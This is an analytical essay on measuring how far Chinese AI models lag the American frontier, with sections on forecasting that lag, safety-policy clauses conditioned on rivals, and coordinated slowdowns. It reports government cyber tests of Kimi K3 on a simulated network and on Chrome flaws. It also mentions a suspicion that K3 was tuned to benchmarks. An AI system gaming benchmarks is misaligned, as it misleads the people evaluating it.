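Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day and averages the results. The lag grows by a day each day until a new Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. An estimate made on the day a Chinese model is released, like most of those for V4, therefore measures the lag at its shortest.

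A model's score can change long after its release. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds tests, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July. In the table behind the seven-month average, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 146.8. In a table from summer 2026 they scored 146.6 and 147.1, close enough to count as equal under the one-point rule. That would cut V3.2's lag on its release day, 1 December 2025, from about seven and a half months to under four, although neither model had changed.

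Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The gap is in scores on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, had about 40 fewer. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 40-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

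The percentage means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent, even though people would vote the same way. The percentage also doesn't measure how far apart the models are in time. Finding that would require looking up when an American model first reached Dola-Seed-2.0's score.

### Kimi K3, from one month to eleven

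Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six.

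A day after the announcement, scaling01 began to work out the lag, first with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and below Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. This gives a backward-looking lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

Scaling01 thinks this index is a poor measure of general capability, because 58 per cent of it is work with software agents and short programming problems, and it does not account for how hard each benchmark is. He prefers the ECI, but K3 did not have an ECI score yet, so he first predicted one of 158.3 from the Artificial Analysis result. When Epoch AI published its first test results for K3, he used them to calculate a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90 per cent range from 153.9 to 158.2. By his figures, this placed K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released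 on 5 March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

Small differences in scores can shift that bracket. Epoch AI's summer table puts GPT-5.3-Codex at 155.85, a third of a point above K3. On those figures, K3 would fall between GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, and GPT-5.3-Codex, and its lag would be 5.3 to 7.1 months. Scaling01 also fitted trend lines to each country's best models, which smooths out the jumps between individual models, and got a lag of 6.1 months.

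For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Mythos had no ECI score either, so scaling01 took the score Anthropic had published on its own version of the index and converted it to about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and their trend line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the Mythos announcement.

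| Method | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 28 May or 9 June | 16 July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | | | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest models | 5 February or 5 March | 16 July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | | | 6.1 months |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, Moonshot's trend | 7 April | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months |
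| Forward to Mythos Preview, trend of all Chinese models | 7 April | 7 March 2027 | 11 months |

The last two rows cannot both be right. The best Chinese model is at least as good as Moonshot's best, so if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, a Chinese model will have reached it by then. The rows differ because they come from straight lines drawn through different sets of past models. The 90 per cent range for Moonshot's date runs from early November to late February, but that range holds only if the trend continues and 161 is the right target. If Mythos Preview is really at 158, K3 may nearly have caught up already. If it is at 166, Moonshot would need more than four months longer than scaling01 estimated.

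If each month is worth $1 billion, as in the invented case, the leader's contribution would be less than $2 billion based on the first row and $8.6 billion based on Moonshot's trend. The second estimate is much less certain but, unlike the first, it is an estimate of the right quantity.

Thezvi thinks K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that "the months are denser now". When the frontier moves faster, the same gap in capability equals fewer months, so the number of months since the frontier was at a rival's current level can shrink even while the rival falls further behind in points.

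### Seven weeks at the top

The leading American developers are much closer to one another. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and no model since has led for much more than three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to the summer of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

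A training run takes about three months, so a rival that takes the lead after seven weeks would probably have released its model soon even without the model it overtook.

Seven weeks is not exactly how long rivals take to catch up, because a model also loses the lead when its own developer releases a better one. Many of the changes were also too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026 and scored 161.3, and Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days later and scored 161.0. The uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide. It is fair to say that Anthropic had matched OpenAI within seven weeks, but the scores don't show which model was better.

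In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 first on its index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Meta was the third-ranked developer.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Almost all these lags run from one release to another, but a developer has a capability from the day it finishes the model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If both developers hold their models back for the same time, the delays cancel. Otherwise,

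lag between completions = lag between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay

If Moonshot releases a model as good as Mythos Preview on 23 December, two weeks after finishing it, the lag is 8.6 months between releases and about 9.5 months between completions. Scaling01 thinks American developers test their models for longer than Chinese ones do, which could add about a month to the American lead. Release dates are the right measure of when software firms can start using a model to fix things, but a developer can use its own model for research as soon as it is finished, so completion dates are better for comparing research progress.

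Epoch AI warns that closed developers do not always release their best models, so its figures may understate how far open models are behind. Scaling01 wrote in July that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both were on the Artificial Analysis index by September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points higher than OpenAI's previous model. That supports his claim somewhat, but it is hard to tell how much because he considers the index a poor guide to general capability.

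Rivals can also hold models back. An unreleased Chinese model would make the true lag shorter than the measured one, and outsiders can't tell from release dates which developer is holding back more.

### Why public tests flatter followers

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well. Followers seem to do this more. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the benchmarks, because the model has very strong scores but is brittle elsewhere. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of Moonshot's competitors.)

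The lag measured on private benchmarks may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Claude Opus 4.7, itself a closed model, first decided which data points to accept, and the analysts overruled it only to add points it had rejected. But developers also train on the sort of task that appears in private tests, so the lag on ordinary work could be longer than eight to ten months.

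Estimates also differ on whether open models are catching up. In the same analysis, the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, as The Decoder reports. These estimates used different tests and different rules for matching models, so it is hard to tell which trend is real.

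### When the average hides the capability that matters

K3 ranked first among models at writing front-end code for websites, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder, it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 per cent. An average that puts K3 a few months behind is wrong for both kinds of work, because K3 is ahead in the first and further behind than that in the second.

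K3's general scores are also a poor guide to the capability in the invented case, and none of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published tested cybersecurity. A week later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

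K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best models did so in six and seven. Whether K3 has caught up therefore depends on how reliable an attacker needs it to be. A criminal who can try ten times, with the same one-in-ten chance each time, has about a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. (The simulated network had no defenders, and real attackers risk setting off an alarm.)

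The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 achieved it for none. The testers did not convert this result into months. They could measure the follow time for this capability only once a Moonshot model succeeded.

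## What an uncertain estimate can support

Until a rival succeeds, anyone who wants to credit or blame the leader has to rely on a forecast of when the rival will. People usually quote the forecast as a single number of months, which can describe the typical case fairly well and still be badly wrong about how much the leader is likely to have contributed.

### A small chance of a long wait

In the invented case with two independent rivals, the expected wait for the first of them was 4.3 months. Now suppose there is also a one in five chance that neither rival's method works. If neither works, the world would have waited 60 months, by which time the capability would be obsolete.

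After t months, the chance that no rival has arrived is now 0.8 × e^(−0.231t) + 0.2. It falls to one half after 4.2 months, so that is the median wait. Without the added doubt the median was 3 months, so it has barely moved. The mean moves a great deal:

mean wait = 0.8 × 4.3 + 0.2 × 60 ≈ 15.5 months

At $1 billion a month, the leader's expected contribution is about $15.5 billion, and $12 billion of that comes from the one-in-five chance.

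| Chance that neither rival has a working method | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 5% | 3.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 3.5 months | 9.9 months |
| 20% | 4.2 months | 15.5 months |
| 40% | 7.8 months | 26.6 months |

Someone could therefore be right that rivals are typically about four months behind and still understate the leader's expected credit almost fourfold. They could understate its expected blame by the same factor. If criminals use the capability to do $1 billion of damage a month, the leader's expected share is also $15.5 billion.

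Records of past cases tend to leave out long waits, as they did for open models, because a wait that hasn't ended has no final length to record. Out of a hundred capabilities like this one, about twenty would have no recorded wait yet, and the average of the rest would be 4.3 months.

The mean is the right figure for total credit or total harm, but not for judging a single event. If criminals used the developer's model to empty a bank account in mid-March, the excuse that they could have used a rival's model holds only if one would have been available by then. The chance of that is about 35 per cent in mid-March and 74 per cent in mid-December, and it stays below 80 per cent for the full five years.

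The one-in-five chance and the 60-month wait are both made up. If the long wait were 24 months, the mean would be 8.3 months. Hardly anyone can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance of a dead end from a 20 per cent chance, yet with a 60-month wait, going from one to the other more than doubles the mean. An expected contribution is therefore much less certain than a median lag, even though it is what matters for credit.

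### Rivals that fail together

It might seem that a second rival makes a long wait very unlikely. That depends on whether the two would fail for the same reason. Suppose each rival, taken alone, has a one-in-five chance of using a method that will never work. If their failures are independent, both fail only 4 per cent of the time, and one fails 32 per cent of the time, which leaves a single rival with an average wait of 8.7 months:

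0.64 × 4.3 + 0.32 × 8.7 + 0.04 × 60 ≈ 7.9 months

If both use the same method, they fail together 20 per cent of the time, and the mean is 15.5 months again. The expected wait has nearly doubled, though neither rival has changed. Adding eight more rivals with the same method would shorten the wait if the method worked, but there would still be a 20 per cent chance that they all failed.

Most AI developers train Transformers on similar text. They also hire from one another and share suppliers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a market in datasets and practice tasks for training models, where leading developers pay a premium for the newest material and others buy much of it months later for far less. Models trained on the same practice tasks will probably have some of the same gaps.

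If the rivals were using the leader's method, the leader's success shows that the method works, and it would have worked just as well without the leader. So the risk of a shared dead end is mostly the risk that the rivals had all settled on a different approach. That risk was real for large language models in 2019, when Google and Meta could have built them and chose not to. It is much smaller for a model that improves on last year's by the usual methods.

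Rivals can also depend on the leader itself. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and thinks they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on the Americans' work. The larger figure starts from an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation closes about half of that gap.

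These numbers are rough. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. If each doubling is worth the same number of months, IFP's method would give a lead of about ten months instead of 13, though the two ratios may not cover the same set of companies. ChinaTalk's adjustment would add two months to the lead because American developers hold finished models back for longer.

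If the estimates are even roughly right, six Chinese developers on a list of possible replacements for an American leader should not count as six independent chances, because most of them would be delayed for the same reason if new American models stopped appearing.

### Distant for credit, close for blame

Because the estimates are so uncertain, a developer can choose the one that suits it. It gains by describing its rivals as far behind when it claims credit for a benefit, and as close behind when it is held responsible for a harm.

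A developer can use an uncertain estimate to make a harmful capability look beneficial without saying anything false. Suppose a capability does $1 billion of good and $2 billion of harm every month, and the wait is the uncertain one above, with a median of 4.2 months and a mean of 15.5. Using the median, the leader did $4.2 billion of good and $8.4 billion of harm. Using the mean, it did $15.5 billion of good and $31 billion of harm. Either way, it did more harm than good. But if it uses the mean for the good and the median for the harm, it can report a net benefit of about $7 billion and defend each figure separately.

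A developer should use the same estimate for benefits and harms unless it has a good reason not to. If it says it brought a benefit forward by two years, it should accept that it brought the harm forward by two years as well. Sometimes two dates are justified. For example, a bank may refuse to use a Chinese model that a criminal would use, so without the developer the benefits would have arrived later than the harms. In that case the developer should say so and give both dates.

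Public statements by AI developers are seldom precise enough to fail this check outright. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Dario Amodei as saying in October 2026 that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Amodei is claiming credit for a sacrifice, and the claim holds only if rivals were several months behind. Anyone who accepts it should also hold Anthropic responsible for several months of whatever harm Mythos makes possible. The lead may have been smaller than he said, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos on some tests by May.

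Amodei comes closer to passing in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, and concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which most companies don't admit. But he then says that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy". That conclusion requires comparing the two effects, and he doesn't give the size of either.

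thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the comparison and comes out against Anthropic. He accepts that the company induces others to adopt some of its practices. He also thinks that those practices are still woefully inadequate, so that inducing everyone to race is too high a price for them.

Two claims discussed earlier are the hardest to reconcile. Anthropic justifies its existence by saying that powerful AI is coming regardless, which assumes that rivals would build it without Anthropic. It also tells lawmakers that Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models. Both claims can be true if the rivals in the first are American, but Anthropic would have to say so and estimate when American and Chinese developers would each build powerful AI.

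### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have begun to base their commitments on estimates of this kind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

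Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises that if every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs.

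| | All nearby rivals have strong safety measures | At least one does not, or nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival is near | does not arise | delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| A rival is near, or may be | delay until Anthropic matches them | no promise to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. The model in the invented case, which can only attack software, would not qualify.

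The words "soon" and "significant" have no numerical definition. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in and will have to use its judgement.

The more serious problem is the burden of proof. General Groves would not accept that Germany had no bomb while any basis for doubt remained, and Anthropic's first promise likewise applies only when the absence of a rival is clear. In the example with two rivals, there is a one-in-five chance that nobody else would have the capability for five years. That is far from clear, so such a clause would not require a delay. But a delay might still be well worth having. If the leader paused for six months and its rivals carried on exactly as before, the world would get the capability about 3.8 months later on average. The clause therefore lets doubt about rivals remove the duty to pause, even though that doubt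 raises the expected value of pausing.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the same two promises word for word. The surrounding changes are small. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the July text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the promises do not cover. On 19 October the company said it planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

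OpenAI's clause works differently. In the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, its rules on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

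This rule is better in one respect, because OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after the rival has released something, not on the strength of a forecast. The third condition requires a subtraction like MacAskill's. But OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and it is more likely to find a small increase if it assumes that everybody who wants to misuse its model would otherwise have succeeded with the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it came out.

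### How one company's rule releases another

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that the risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

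This argument is reasonable for any one company, but it causes trouble when several adopt it. If two developers are a few weeks apart and each has made a promise like Anthropic's first one, neither can show that it has no competitor nearby. Both are therefore free to go ahead, and each is right that the other is close. They are in the same position as the traders in the mouse experiment.

Rules of the two types can also trigger each other. Suppose the first developer goes ahead with weaker safeguards than it would like because the second is close. If those safeguards are weak enough, the second may relax its own under a clause like OpenAI's. Once it does, the first can no longer say that its competitors have strong safety measures, so its promise to match them lapses too.

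If companies keep their word, the circle can lower safeguards only to certain minimum levels. Anthropic lists protections that it plans to keep whatever others do, including those against helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's fourth condition is meant to do something similar.

A conditional promise can help a group reach an agreement that none of its members would start alone, but only if somebody can verify that the condition holds. Tech Trenches is therefore too quick to object to conditional promises in general. In June it called an earlier Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one rival was sure to refuse.

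### Slowing down together

Several proposals in the second half of 2026 tried to make developers slow down at the same time. A developer can't say that its own restraint changes nothing if every rival that could take its place is also waiting.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. The next day, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek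 a wider agreement that included China.

The evaluators matter most for breaking the circle, because they could tell outsiders whether a rival was keeping its commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to have them, though thezvi writes that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He prefers regulation of all leading American developers because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Such regulation would answer Tech Trenches' objection about the one rival who refuses.

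Developers would also have to agree on what they were limiting. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers stay below a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But each developer uses different data, and training after the first stage can make a model much more capable without changing that score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. The choice of test would matter as much as it did for DeepSeek V4's lag, and companies would have a financial stake in the result.

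Critics also point to what the leader would gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect established companies from new ones. This gives a leader a third use for an estimate. When it proposes a joint slowdown, it gains by describing its rivals as close, because close rivals would otherwise overtake it. The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be a bad idea, because a limit on everyone could preserve the leader's advantage and still give safety researchers time they need.

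On 30 November Amodei proposed that the law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days voluntarily, and that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate the effects:

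| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks |
| Six weeks' delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days (for dangerous capabilities) |

The last figure is so low mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, and all three figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. They are still a useful warning against assuming that a delay at one company delays the world by the same amount.

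### How long a slowdown the lead allows

China is the hardest case for any agreement among American companies. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the sense of China catching up comes largely from anxiety, since Chinese models are consistently months behind in tests. If she is right, better measurements alone will not persuade people to slow down.

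The effect of a slowdown also depends on how much of China's progress is independent. In IFP's figures, American computing power is worth a lead of 13 months, and Chinese developers recover half of it through distillation, which leaves them 6.5 months behind. Suppose American developers halved their speed for a year, making six months' progress instead of twelve. If Chinese developers kept their old speed regardless, their lag would shrink to half a month. But if they still recovered half of whatever lead American computing power provides, that lead would fall from 13 months to seven, and their lag would fall only to 3.5 months. The calculation is crude and assumes that China gets no more chips. It does support ChinaTalk's conclusion that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

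Withholding finished models could set American developers back even less. If they held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. This argument applies only to the part of Chinese progress that relies on American models, and it applies better to general users than to a developer's own research, which can continue in private.

Lifland accepts that the United States has a lead but thinks that making very advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any estimate of the lead allows. He therefore wants American developers to pause their research now and the government to seek a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. They disagree mostly about how long safety work will take, so a better estimate of the lead would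 not settle the disagreement.

### Recording a forecast and scoring it

A developer that wants others to believe its estimates could start by writing them down before it releases a model, because afterwards it is too easy to remember having expected whatever happened. The forecast should give chances for several dates and include the chance that no rival arrives at all. On 1 January, the leader with two rivals could record the first column of figures below. A forecaster who was certain that both rivals had working methods would record the second.

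| A rival will have arrived by the end of | With a one-in-five chance of a dead end | With no chance of a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| March | 40% | 50% |
| June | 60% | 75% |
| December | 75% | 94% |
| December of the following year | 80% | almost 100% |

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average, across the dates, of the squared difference between the chance the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

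If a rival arrives in early June, the cautious forecaster scores 0.11 and the certain one 0.08. If no rival arrives within two years, they score 0.43 and 0.67. Scoring forecasts on a single capability can therefore reward overconfidence, and usually will if rivals usually arrive. The scores become informative only after a developer has forecast rivals for many capabilities, including some for which no rival arrived. The analyst scaling01 did part of this publicly in July by predicting when Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, with a range of dates.

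Somebody outside the company should hold a record of its forecasts. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date for its training run, so nobody could check that the company had postponed it. Outsiders couldn't check a private forecast either. The evaluators now inside some developers could keep a dated copy, or Anthropic could put its forecasts in the risk reports it already publishes. Readers could then see what Anthropic meant by a significant lead before it had to decide whether it still had one.

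Events can test a developer's forecast of what its rivals will do in a world that contains the leader. The developer should also record a separate forecast of when those rivals would have arrived without its help. No event can test that forecast directly, but parts of it lead to predictions that outsiders can check. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI reports similar success at hiding its models' reasoning. If distillation is worth 6.5 months to Chinese developers, as IFP estimates, their lag should grow as the models they trained on older data go out of date. If the lag stays at about seven months, either IFP's estimate was probably too high or the distillers have found another way in, as Anthropic expects them to.
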